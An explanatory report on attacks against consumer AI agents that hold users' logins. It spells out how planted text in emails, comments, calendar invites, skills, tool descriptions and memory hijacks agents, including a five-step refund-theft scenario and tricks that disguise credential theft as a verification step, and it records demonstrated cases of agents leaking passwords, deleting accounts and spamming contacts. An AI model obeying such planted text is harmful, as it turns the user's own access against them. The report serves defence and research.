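# Attacks on consumer AI agents that hold a user's credentials, and the products that defend them

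## What is a custodial agent, and what does it hold?

A custodial agent is a consumer AI agent that acts inside a user's own accounts, using access the user has given it. It can read the user's mail, order from the user's shop account or change a setting at the user's bank, and the service on the other end will usually process the action as the user's own. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, describe the wider class of "language model agents": systems built around a language model that plan and carry out complex digital tasks with limited human input. The word "custodial" picks out the ones that hold something of somebody else's while they work, such as a password or a live login. (A related legal term, "custodial user agent", has its own definition, which matters mainly for deciding who bears a loss.)

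Nobody designed online accounts for agents to operate. Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *Delegation Rights* that for much of the internet's history, the person who held an account also operated it. Search engines stayed outside the account, and browser extensions mostly changed how a page looked. An agent operates the account with authority borrowed from the user, so in principle it may do only what the user could do by hand. That still allows a great deal in a mailbox the user has kept for fifteen years. Anyone who manages to steer the agent gets the same powers without breaking into anything.

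### The agent loop

These products all run much the same loop. The software gives the language model the user's request and a view of the current page or message, as text, a screenshot or both. The model picks an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field. The software carries out the action and gives the model the resulting page. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs something from the user. The installation permissions for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, cover both halves of the loop. One permission lets it read the text on web pages, and another, called "debugger", lets it click, type and take screenshots.

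Providers interrupt the loop at chosen points to give the user control. According to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's help page for the agent in its Chrome browser, the user first sees a plan and clicks to start it. The agent is meant to ask again before it sends a message, submits a form or modifies data, and it may hand the task back to the user for steps like finalising a payment or creating an account. Between those points it reads and clicks by itself. Google also tells users that monitoring their tasks is their most important protection, although the appeal of such agents is that nobody has to watch them.

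### The products in late 2026

Some agents work in the browser, often in tabs the user already has open. Google's auto browse can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. Its help page lists a limit of 20 multi-step tasks a day on the AI Pro plan and 200 on the more expensive Ultra plan. On 4 December 2026, Google extended the feature to its cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Chrome gained control of tabs on 15 October. Its Chat mode can only read open tabs, while its Work mode can send messages, fill in forms and download files (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*).

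Separate AI browsers have done less well. OpenAI launched one, Atlas, in October 2025 and set 9 August 2026 as its shutdown date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026). The same article described Perplexity's Comet as losing momentum and a third browser, Dia, as retreating to business customers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) reported that OpenAI moved Atlas's agent features into its desktop app and a Chrome extension. So agents increasingly run in the browsers people already use, which hold logins built up over years.

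Hosted assistants run on the provider's computers and connect to the user's mail, calendar and documents. *Introducing Gemini Spark* (Google, 2026) presents Spark as a personal agent that keeps working when the user's laptop is closed or phone is locked. In a demonstration that Gizmodo described in May 2026, Spark compiled a guest list for a block party and updated it whenever a related email came in. An incoming email is therefore enough to set the agent working, and anyone who has the user's address can send one. OpenAI's counterpart is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists tasks such as comparing utility plans from inside the user's account, and the browser keeps working after the user leaves the conversation.

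Some agents run on the user's own computer. The best known is OpenClaw, which users typically command through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to *Security*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the assistant can execute arbitrary commands on the machine, read and write files, and send messages to anyone through the channels it can access. By default it runs commands without asking for approval, which the project says is intentional for an assistant with a single trusted user. Users can extend it with skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. OpenClaw is now a large project, and Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counted 933 contributors to the version released on 30 August. Hermes Agent is a similar assistant.

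The groups increasingly overlap. Since 30 July, Gemini Spark has been able to use the accounts a user is logged into in Chrome, and the passwords saved there, if the user permits it (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). The feature started in the US. If the user's computer goes offline during a task, Spark may finish the task in a remote browser run by Google. The Stop button in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing, but Google notes that Gemini may then look for another way to continue. Cancelling the task requires a different Stop button, in Spark's text box.

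### Four ways to hand over access

A delegated credential is anything that lets the agent act as the user. The four common kinds differ a good deal in how much access they grant.

| Credential | What it permits | How long it lasts | How the user ends it | What the platform sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Nearly everything the user can do, often including changing the password | Until the user changes it | Change the password and sign out other sessions | An ordinary login |
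| Logged-in session | Whatever the site allows without a fresh login | Until it expires or the user signs out | Sign out, or clear the site's data in the agent's browser | Usually just the user; some cloud browsers identify themselves |
| Scoped access token | Only the permissions on a list, such as reading mail | Until it expires, though software can often renew it | Withdraw the app's permission at the platform | Which app is connected, but often not whether agent or user acted |
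| Payment token | Payments within set terms | Until the purchase or an expiry date | Cancel it with the issuer | A payment credential, sometimes with proof of the user's approval |

Providers try to keep the user's password away from the model. When ChatGPT's cloud browser reaches a login page, the user types their login details into a secure form that sends them straight to the remote browser. OpenAI states that the model cannot see these details and that ChatGPT does not store them. A second model checks the login request for signs of phishing before the user sees it. Google gets a similar result by having its password manager sign in, and the user can edit the list of permitted sites.

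After login, a session cookie keeps the agent in the account. The cookie is a small file that the site places in the browser, and according to Notebookcheck it is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. The cloud browser keeps the session for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Clearing it signs that browser out, but a stolen copy of the cookie may keep working until the site ends the session.

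Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent with its own browser, can import cookies from the user's existing browser. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, the import list labels banking, email and sign-in sites and puts them at the top. Every site on the list starts out selected, even though Anthropic strongly advises on the same page against using the browser for financial accounts. Anthropic does block sites it considers high-risk. Logins in the Cowork browser stay available to Claude in later sessions on that computer.

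Where the browser runs determines how much the platform can see of a session. An agent in the user's own Chrome uses the user's cookies on the user's machine. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, South (2025) judges it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. ChatGPT's cloud browser is easier to spot because it attaches a cryptographic signature to each web request, which lets a site check that the request came from ChatGPT (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*). The signature identifies the provider but does not prove that a particular user approved a particular action. Proving that would require a signed credential for the delegation itself.

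Scoped access tokens are the tidier arrangement. The user signs in at the platform, sees the permissions the app requests, and agrees; the platform then issues a token that works only for those things. The usual standard is OAuth, and South calls its consent screen the primary mechanism for agents that connect to services like email and social media. This arrangement still has weaknesses. A token can expire before a long task finishes, so the software has to renew it. Revocation can be slow to take effect, especially when one agent has passed access on to another. People who face a stream of permission requests start approving them by reflex. Scopes also usually cover a type of action rather than a specific task, so permission to read mail tends to cover all the mail, even if the task needs only one receipt.

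Payment tokens come closest to limiting access to a single purpose. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records called mandates. An Intent Mandate records the user's instruction, and a Cart Mandate records approval of one specific purchase. For a task the user has authorised in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. Another scheme, KYAPay, combines verified identity claims and payment details in one token, for an agent dealing with a shop where the user has no account.

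The consumer products above mostly rely on a cruder safeguard, which is to involve the user before money moves. Coimbra and Dsilva describe Spark handing the task back to the user for payments, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat. But many shops keep the customer's card on file. If a shop charges that card without asking for anything more, a logged-in session works as a payment credential, even if the user didn't mean to give the agent one.

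### The parties

Zhang and Xu's economic model has three players: the user, the provider that operates the agent, and the platform (the shop, bank or mail service) on which the agent acts. A security analysis needs two more. One is whoever writes content on the platform, including sellers, reviewers, advertisers and anyone with the user's email address. The agent reads what they write, though they may have no agreement with the user or the provider. The other is the security vendor, which sells protection to one of the other parties and may have no control over the agent or the platform.

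One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, runs the mail service, makes the browser and operates the agent. A person running OpenClaw at home is both user and agent provider, so nobody else will fix a bad configuration. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish "platform agents", which serve the companies that control them, from "agent advocates", which answer only to the user. They expect platform agents to dominate by default.

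Some platforms object to agents using their services. Zhang and Xu cite Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over AI shopping and WeChat's dispute with the Doubao assistant. A platform may have good reasons to object, since automated use can weaken its fraud signals and, on a messaging service, expose messages from people who never agreed to have an agent read them. It may also want to protect its advertising. Blocking agents can serve both security or privacy and advertising, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which the platform intended.

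### Confused deputies and injected instructions

A confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of an attacker who lacks that authority. Access controls don't flag the misuse, because the program has permission for each action it takes.

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker only has to be able to write somewhere the agent will read, and needs no contact with the user.

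Injection is one way to confuse a deputy, but there are simpler ones. OpenClaw warns that if several untrusted people can message the same agent, they all share its authority over its tools, and that most failures happen simply because someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked. An owner can fix that by limiting who can message the agent. This doesn't stop injection, because the emails, web pages and attachments that the agent reads for its owner can also carry instructions.

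### Returning a pair of shoes

Suppose a user asks an agent to return shoes bought online and get the refund onto the user's card. The agent has an access token for the user's email and a logged-in session at the shop, where the card is on file. It searches the email for the order confirmation, opens the order at the shop, reads the return terms, fills in the form, chooses where the refund goes, and searches the email again for the shipping label. In doing so, it reads text from the shop, the seller, and quite possibly strangers whose emails turned up in the search.

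The mailbox is probably the most valuable target. Google's examples of prompt injection include an agent that posts private information from a user's emails on a public website and one that sends the emails to an outside service. Password-reset links and login codes also arrive by email, so an attacker who can read the inbox may be able to get into accounts the agent never used. If the token also allows sending, the attacker can email the user's contacts in the user's name.

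An attacker with access to the shop account would see the user's home address, phone number and purchase history. They could also change the delivery address, order goods, redirect the shoes, or turn the refund into a gift card and take the code. A safeguard that checks only payments could miss the gift card, because a refund isn't a payment.

The attacker can spend on a stored card without learning its number, since shops normally display only the last few digits. Gift cards are an obvious purchase because they need no delivery address. A confirmation request before checkout would let the user stop the purchase, if they read it. If the agent can delete email, the attacker could have it delete the order confirmation before the user sees it.

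## How does text on a page take control of an agent?

In the shoe return, only the user has the authority to give the agent orders. But the language model receives the user's request and everything the agent has read as a single sequence, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which words have authority.

### One sequence of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each turn of the loop, the agent's software combines the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of the steps so far and the contents of the current page, and sends them to the model. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BrowserUse, an open-source agent. The software had converted a web page into a long numbered list of links and buttons, in which the slot for a stranger's comment was just another line.

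Software can label the parts of the model's input, but the labels are text too. Schneier and Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), write that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". If the provider puts special markers around page content, an attacker can type the same markers. An attacker can also claim to outrank the user, even if the provider has told the model to rank the user above the page.

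Providers train their models to disregard instructions in web content, and the models often ignore crude attempts. This training makes a model less likely to follow such instructions but doesn't guarantee that it won't, and a change of wording can defeat it. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) calls this kind of defence an arms race and notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that perfect protection within the model is impossible.

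The model may receive text that the user doesn't see. An attacker can write in white on a white background, or put the instructions far down a page where few people scroll. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with AI features in early 2026, all of them gave the model parts of the page that were out of view. Two, ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome, also gave it elements that the page hid from human readers. If nobody is watching the agent, the attacker can put the instructions in a visible comment instead.

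### Walls between websites

Browsers have long had a strong defence against one website interfering with another. The same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading or changing a page from a different one. An "origin" is the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port number, so the http and https versions of one address count as separate origins. The policy is why people can keep their bank open in one tab while they read a dubious forum in another.

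The policy restricts scripts, but an agent works from outside both pages, as the user does. It can read the forum and then click buttons at the bank. The forum's code never touches the bank's page, so the browser has nothing to block.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the injected text as effectively a "script" for the agent. The paper focuses on the agent's history of what it has read. If the agent saw the user's home address in an email, the address is still in that history when the agent opens an attacker's page, and instructions there can get the agent to type it into a form. Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. A user might ask the agent to write a summary of a page in a text box on that page, and the agent might include material embedded from another site. Wang and colleagues found such leaks consistently across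 the five browsers they tested.

Many errands require the agent to move information from one place to another, so a defense can't block every transfer. To return shoes, for example, the agent has to copy an order number from the user's email into the shop's form.

Other web defences have the same gap. In cross-site scripting, an attacker puts code in something like a comment, and it runs with the site's authority. Sites strip out anything that could run as code, but they leave plain English in place. According to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), that text can then direct an agent to perform the same actions that the stripping denied to scripts. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* draws a similar comparison with cross-site request forgery, where a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site while the visitor is logged in there. Sites usually stop this with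 a secret token in their own forms, which an outside page can't supply, but an agent opens the real form and submits it with the token.

A user's exposure depends on the browser. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Firefox's AI mode received only the main page's text, after the user pressed a button, and took no actions on websites, so an injection there could do little. Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all let the agent read content that a page had embedded from other sites. On Atlas, the researchers got a malicious page to steal such content. Their university, the University of Washington, compared this to an ad on an email site taking information from the user's emails. On the other three, they found the conditions for the attack but didn't complete one. When the outer page is the malicious one, the attack also requires the sensitive site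 to allow embedding, which limits the targets.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. That description is accurate, since the researchers assumed that an attacker could inject instructions and examined what the browser would do next. They concluded that in such browsers the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

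### The shoe return in five steps

An attacker who wanted the refund for the shoes could get it like this.

1. The attacker places the text. They send out emails that look like return notices from a popular shop, so that an agent searching for an order will find one. They don't need to know who has bought shoes.
2. The agent reads it. Looking for the shipping label, it opens the email, and the software passes the whole message to the model, including the part below the signature.
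3. The model accepts the text as part of the task. According to the email, the shop can't release the refund until the customer completes one more step. Returns often do involve one more step.
4. The agent acts with the user's access. In the logged-in shop session, it switches the refund from the user's card to a gift card. The shop processes a request from a customer in good standing.
5. The money leaves. The agent finds the gift card code in the mailbox and opens a web address with the code inside it, supposedly to confirm the return. The address belongs to the attacker, whose server records the code.

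Most of the attack uses the mailbox, the shop and the agent as their makers intended. The failure occurs at the third step, inside the model, where neither the shop nor the mail provider can see it. The attack can still fail after that if the provider blocks the agent from changing refunds, or if the agent asks for approval and the user notices that the question mentions a gift card.

### Demonstrations on real products

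Security researchers have carried out the whole sequence on products that anyone could install. They used test accounts, so their demonstrations prove that the attacks worked but don't measure how often criminals use them. The researchers also have commercial interests, because Brave makes a browser that competes with the one it attacked, and Zenity and LayerX are security companies.

The Brave case is the simplest. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described in *Agentic Browser Security* how they hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. A Comet user opened the post and clicked the button to summarise the page. Comet had access to every site where the user was logged in. Following the hidden instructions, it looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and started a new login, which made Perplexity send a one-time passcode to the user's Gmail. Comet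 then opened Gmail, read the passcode, and posted it with the email address as a reply on Reddit. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

Comet failed at the third step because it passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. The fourth step was also easy because Comet had access to Gmail, which it didn't need to summarise a Reddit post, and the attack ran without any further input from the user.

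Perplexity released a fix on 27 July, two days after Brave's report, but Brave found on 28 July that it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed. After publishing on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully addressed this kind of attack. Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*. Both accounts may be accurate if Perplexity meant the specific attack and Brave meant the general method.

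Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, its name for a family of such weaknesses, on 3 March 2026. The attacks on Comet began with a calendar invitation that looked normal at the top but contained the instructions further down. Zenity calls these attacks "zero-click", although the user has to ask Comet to deal with the meeting. In one version, Zenity Labs got Comet to browse the folders on the user's computer, open sensitive files and leak their contents.

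The other version targeted the user's passwords. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how Comet could use the browser extension of 1Password, a password manager. In the setup Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed in to the 1Password website automatically. Comet opened the site, searched for an entry, revealed the password and sent it out by loading a web address that contained it. In another attempt, Comet changed the password of the 1Password account and sent the attacker the Secret Key, a long code that customers need along with their password to sign in on a new device. A second login factor would have prevented that takeover, but not the theft of individual passwords.

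Zenity calls this failure "intent collision". The model merges the user's request and the attacker's text into one plan, in which every action looks like progress on the meeting. The text disguised even the theft, by presenting the final web address as a way to confirm attendance. Comet also had no firm barrier at the fourth step to keep it out of the password vault.

1Password decided that the behaviour wasn't a vulnerability in its own product, but on 30 January 2026 it published an advisory and hardening measures. Customers can turn off automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before it fills in a password. On 13 February, Perplexity improved detection, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and added a setting that keeps it off chosen sites. Zenity thinks this setting is the strongest of Perplexity's changes because it works however the model interprets what it reads. But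 users had to block each site themselves, and 1Password left its old defaults in place. *A Calendar Invite Was All It Took* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Register, reports that researchers bypassed a first patch for the file-stealing version within days in January and that the February fix appears to have worked.

In August 2026, Zenity showed PleaseFix attacks at the Black Hat security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Edge among the targets. Zenity considered Atlas the best defended browser it had tested. But when a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, a comment under a post on X diverted it into sending phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another test, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address. Code in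 Atlas stopped the agent from pressing the final purchase button, and Zenity never got past that block. But Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, can place orders, and Atlas asked it to place this one, which made Rufus a confused deputy too, although nobody had injected anything into it.

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the attack on Claude in Chrome, which began when a user asked for a summary of recent messages and one email contained hidden text. The researchers copied the inbox and shared every file in the user's Google Drive with their own account. They also took over Slack and X accounts by triggering a login or password reset and having the agent watch Gmail for the code, much as Brave had done a year earlier. Anthropic classified the report as "informative", and OpenAI acknowledged the risks on Atlas. SecurityWeek described both sets of findings as unpatched.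 OpenAI was retiring Atlas that same month, and Zenity's tests don't show whether the same attacks work on the ChatGPT features that replaced it.

LayerX's BioShocking attack, published in mid-2026, disguises credential theft as a game. The user asks the agent to play a web puzzle that rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent has worked out that "incorrect" moves win, the game sends it to what looks like another page of the puzzle, with instructions to copy some text from there. That page redirects to the user's repository on GitHub, a site for storing code, where the user is logged in. The agent copies a username and password and hands them over to finish the game.

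LayerX got this to work on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. It attributes the failure to the third step, where the agents applied the rules of the game to a real account. None of them asked for confirmation before copying from GitHub. The credentials were in a plain file that LayerX had put there for the test. The attack also requires more of the victim than receiving a calendar invitation, because the victim has to visit the attacker's page and ask an agent to play. LayerX gives no success rates.

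The vendors' responses varied. LayerX lists OpenAI's status as fixed, Perplexity's as "closed / ignored" and Anthropic's as "patch failed". The makers of the other three browsers didn't respond.

### Finding the right place to plant text

In all these cases, people chose where to put the instructions. MUZZLE, built by Syros and colleagues at Northeastern University and Mozilla, automates that choice. It uses several language models in different roles to attack web agents inside a closed set of imitation websites.

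MUZZLE first has the agent do an ordinary task, such as replying to a forum post, and records everything the model receives and does. It then picks out the parts of each page that the agent used and ranks them by how visible they are to the agent, what privileges an attacker would need to write there and how much text would fit. It also gives the agent the harmful goal as if the user had asked for it, to learn which clicks the goal requires.

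Next, MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the most promising spot and repeats the task to find where the placeholder appears in the model's input. It tests instructions in that position, rewriting them until the model starts to deviate from the task. It then does a full run with the instructions in place. If the attack fails, another model analyzes why. If the agent received the text but didn't act on it, MUZZLE changes the wording. If the text was cut short or never reached the agent, MUZZLE moves to the next spot.

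Planted text worked best in comments and replies on all three sites tested: a code-hosting site, a forum and a classified-ads marketplace. Any user can post them, and the agent reads them as it works. New forum posts mostly moved down the feed before the agent reached them, and titles on the code-hosting site were too short to hold the instructions.

Syros and colleagues also tested the separate effects of placement and wording, using one goal on the code-hosting site. Carefully developed instructions in a randomly chosen place and plain instructions in a well-chosen place each failed in all five runs. Carefully developed instructions in a well-chosen place succeeded in two of five runs, without any of the later corrections. So an old attack that fails on a new agent is weak evidence of safety unless someone has adapted it to that agent. Adapting it is quick, as one successful run on the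 forum took about 15 minutes.

MUZZLE completed 44 end-to-end attacks on four web applications. The fourth was a database tool, which the agent reached from the marketplace. The 44 are successful runs out of 100 in the published results, and each run could include several attempts. They cover 19 combinations of goal, model and agent software, so they don't represent 44 separate weaknesses. Among other things, the agents deleted user accounts, posted scam links and changed the email address on a marketplace account to one the attacker controlled. In one run, an agent that was supposed to be answering questions on the code site logged in to the forum with stored credentials and deleted the user's account there.

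These agents had no dedicated defences against injection, and they ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, which are old models as of late 2026. The results are more useful for understanding how attacks succeed than for estimating how often they would succeed against current products.

### Why a "verification step" works

The most successful attack on GPT-4o stole the user's forum password. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 tended not to leak it when the planted text directly told them to. MUZZLE disguised the theft as a verification step required to finish the user's task, and sent the agent to a fake login page. GPT-4o entered the username and password in four of five runs, and GPT-4.1 in three.

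Syros and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but the agent's role suggests one. Safety training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, and an instruction to give a stranger someone's password is easy to recognise. But websites routinely ask users to log in before continuing, and the agent holds the password so that it can do so. Refusing would also mean abandoning the user's task, so the model's training to be helpful now helps the attacker. To detect the fraud, the model would have to check whether the login page really belongs to the forum. Zenity's meeting confirmation and LayerX's puzzle seem to have worked in much the same way, by making the harmful act a step in the task.

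Results were more mixed for acts that are harder to disguise. GPT-4o often stopped when it encountered words such as "delete" or "purge". It adopted the goal of deleting the user's forum account in all five runs but deleted the account in only one. GPT-4.1 usually continued once the text had diverted it, and deleted the account in four runs.

The agent's design also affected how often the attack succeeded. Agent-E, another open-source agent, splits the work between a planner and a component that operates the browser, which reports to the planner only whether each step succeeded. Once the planted text controlled the browser component, the planner couldn't detect what that component was doing or intervene. With GPT-4o as the model in both agents, Agent-E gave an outsider access to the user's code project in four runs out of five, and BrowserUse did so in two.

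## How are the agent's credentials and add-ons attacked directly?

Attackers can also target the agent's add-ons, its saved credentials and other software on the user's device, without waiting for the agent to read a planted email. Some of these attacks are ordinary computer crime adapted to agents, and those have real victims. Others are known mainly from demonstrations by security companies.

### Malicious skills

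An OpenClaw skill is a text file called SKILL.md, sometimes accompanied by a few scripts. When the agent needs the skill, it reads the file and follows the instructions. Most users get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Many legitimate skills require setup, such as downloading a program or pasting a command into the terminal, so users have become used to following setup instructions.

Criminals exploited that habit in early 2026. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, analysed more than 3,016 skills (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). Hundreds looked dangerous, some because of careless programming and others by design. One ClawHub user, hightower6eu, had published 314 skills, all malicious and disguised as tools for jobs like tracking finances or analysing social media.

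One of them, "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. But its setup instructions required the user to download and run a program from elsewhere. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected ZIP file, which scanners generally can't open. On a Mac, a disguised script fetched a version of Atomic Stealer, which copies passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On VirusTotal, 16 engines recognised that final program as malicious.

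VirusTotal spotted the trick by having a language model read the whole skill and summarise what it would do. The same check at ClawHub before publication could have stopped "Yahoo Finance", and VirusTotal recommends that marketplaces scan skills at that point. It also recommends a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. The sandbox only helps if the agent does the installing, because a command that users paste into their own terminal runs outside it.

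Gen (2026), the company behind Norton and Avast, reported that nearly 15% of the skills it had seen contained malicious instructions. The figure comes from a press release for Gen's own skill scanner, which doesn't explain how Gen chose or judged the skills. It is plausible for that time, since hightower6eu's skills alone equalled about a tenth of VirusTotal's total. But one busy publisher can shift the percentage a lot, and the figure doesn't measure how many people installed the malicious skills. The problem continued after February. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another batch, including two that delivered password-stealing malware for Macs.

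### Agents left open to the internet

OpenClaw receives commands through a program called the gateway, which listens on a network port that only the user's own devices should be able to reach. If the port is open to the internet, strangers can find it by scanning, and the main obstacle left is the gateway's access token. Anyone with the token can give the agent orders as its owner would, without needing to inject text.

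In the same February press release, Gen counted more than 18,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet and described them as open for attack. It didn't separate instances that require a token from those that accept commands from anyone, which are in far more danger.

Attackers can also steal a token. That month, Hudson Rock, which tracks stolen credentials, found that malware had copied the gateway token from a victim's computer. The Hacker News (2026) noted that a thief with that token could connect to the victim's agent remotely if the port was exposed. Hudson Rock doesn't report that anyone did. Closing the port to outside connections would have blocked this use of the stolen token.

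### Other software in the same browser

Browser extensions need permission for the sites whose pages they read or change. An extension with access to claude.ai, for example, can't read Gmail unless the user also allows that. In July 2026, Manifold Security published a way around this limit that uses Anthropic's extension, Claude for Chrome.

Any other extension that could run code on claude.ai could fake a click there and start one of Claude for Chrome's nine built-in tasks. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google Doc, three used DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three were practice exercises. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome never checked. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version released on 7 July and confirmed that the check was missing.

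By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran silently. The attacker couldn't write new instructions because Anthropic had limited outside callers to the nine tasks in May, after LayerX showed that an extension could send Claude any prompt. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the patch was weak because it limited the requests without restricting who could send them.

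Manifold demonstrated the trigger by pasting six lines of code into the claude.ai page by hand, but did not show a rogue extension stealing mail. Hexnode, which sells device-management software, had found no public reports of real attacks as of 16 July.

Manifold says that rejecting fake clicks would take one line of code. It reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's earlier report. Users could protect themselves by turning off "Act without asking" and removing extensions with access to claude.ai.

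Anthropic has since changed the default. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier now approves actions it judges safe, unless the user prefers to approve them manually. The classifier compares each action with the user's request. That may not help much against a forged click, because the click supplies the request. The announcement doesn't mention Manifold's finding, so it's unclear whether Anthropic has added the missing check.

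Other assistants have had related flaws. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes how Forever Security used one browser extension to reach the AI in five products, namely Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Each assistant accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com, and the extension inserted code into that page. It needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. The extension could control the agent in every product except Chrome, where it could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone. Google fixed its flaw in January and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. The findings on the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account, and all five attacks were demonstrations.

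Asking for approval doesn't help if the attacker can click "Allow". In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described an attack on Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to Claude on a desktop computer. Forever Security's extension sent instructions through claude.ai and clicked the approval buttons itself. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, but went ahead after the attackers sent a reassuring message posing as the user. The package only opened the Calculator, but it showed that an extension could run code outside the browser, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. A confirmation on the desktop, where the extension couldn't click, would have been much harder to fake. Anthropic decided to retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman maintains that two other Claude features allow the same attack.

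### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server gives the agent tools, such as one that sends WhatsApp messages, and a plain-language description of each. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use and how, so whoever writes a description can hide instructions for the model in it.

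Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an attacker can put malicious instructions in a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to their own server, which offered a tool that gave a random fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description with instructions about WhatsApp. When the user next sent a message, the agent changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history. The agent had read the fact-of-the-day tool's description but never used the tool.

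Cursor, the coding program in the test, asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation box showed only a phone number, which would be hard to check for people who rely on their contact list. The message appeared to contain only the word "Hi" because the chat history was far off to the right, where the user would have to scroll to see it. WhatsApp's encryption didn't stop the attack because the agent sent the history through WhatsApp itself. A sandbox around the malicious server wouldn't have helped, since the server only had to supply text.

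Invariant, which sells security tools for agents, also got an agent to leak the user's contacts with a single WhatsApp message and no malicious server. This ordinary indirect injection was slightly harder than an attack through a malicious server, possibly because models learn to give tool descriptions more authority than the content that tools return.

The swap would have failed if the agent's software had kept a copy of the approved description and asked the user again when it changed. Some programs showed users the description at installation but didn't announce later changes. Keeping a copy doesn't help if the description is malicious from the start, so somebody has to catch the malicious text before the user approves it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one such description, which tells the model to forward the whole conversation to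 the attacker when the user types an everyday phrase, such as "thank you".

Companies face the same problem. In June, Microsoft (2026) described an invoice-checking tool whose altered description makes a finance agent attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to its request. Every step uses access that the company has granted, so the default settings may not trigger an alert. Microsoft reports that such techniques were used against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it names no affected organisation. It advises reviewing changes to a tool's description as strictly as changes to the agent's standing instructions. A company's security staff can do this, but for home users the agent provider would have to, because few users will want to compare two versions of a tool description.

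### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. If an attacker can plant a false note, the attack outlasts the email or page that delivered it. The email in the shoe return, for instance, might cause the agent to record that the user likes refunds as gift cards. Even if the user deleted the email, the agent would still choose a gift card next time.

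There is less evidence here than for malicious skills. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory as one of four ways research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, cites a Check Point report that attackers have begun planting configuration files that agents load and trust across sessions.

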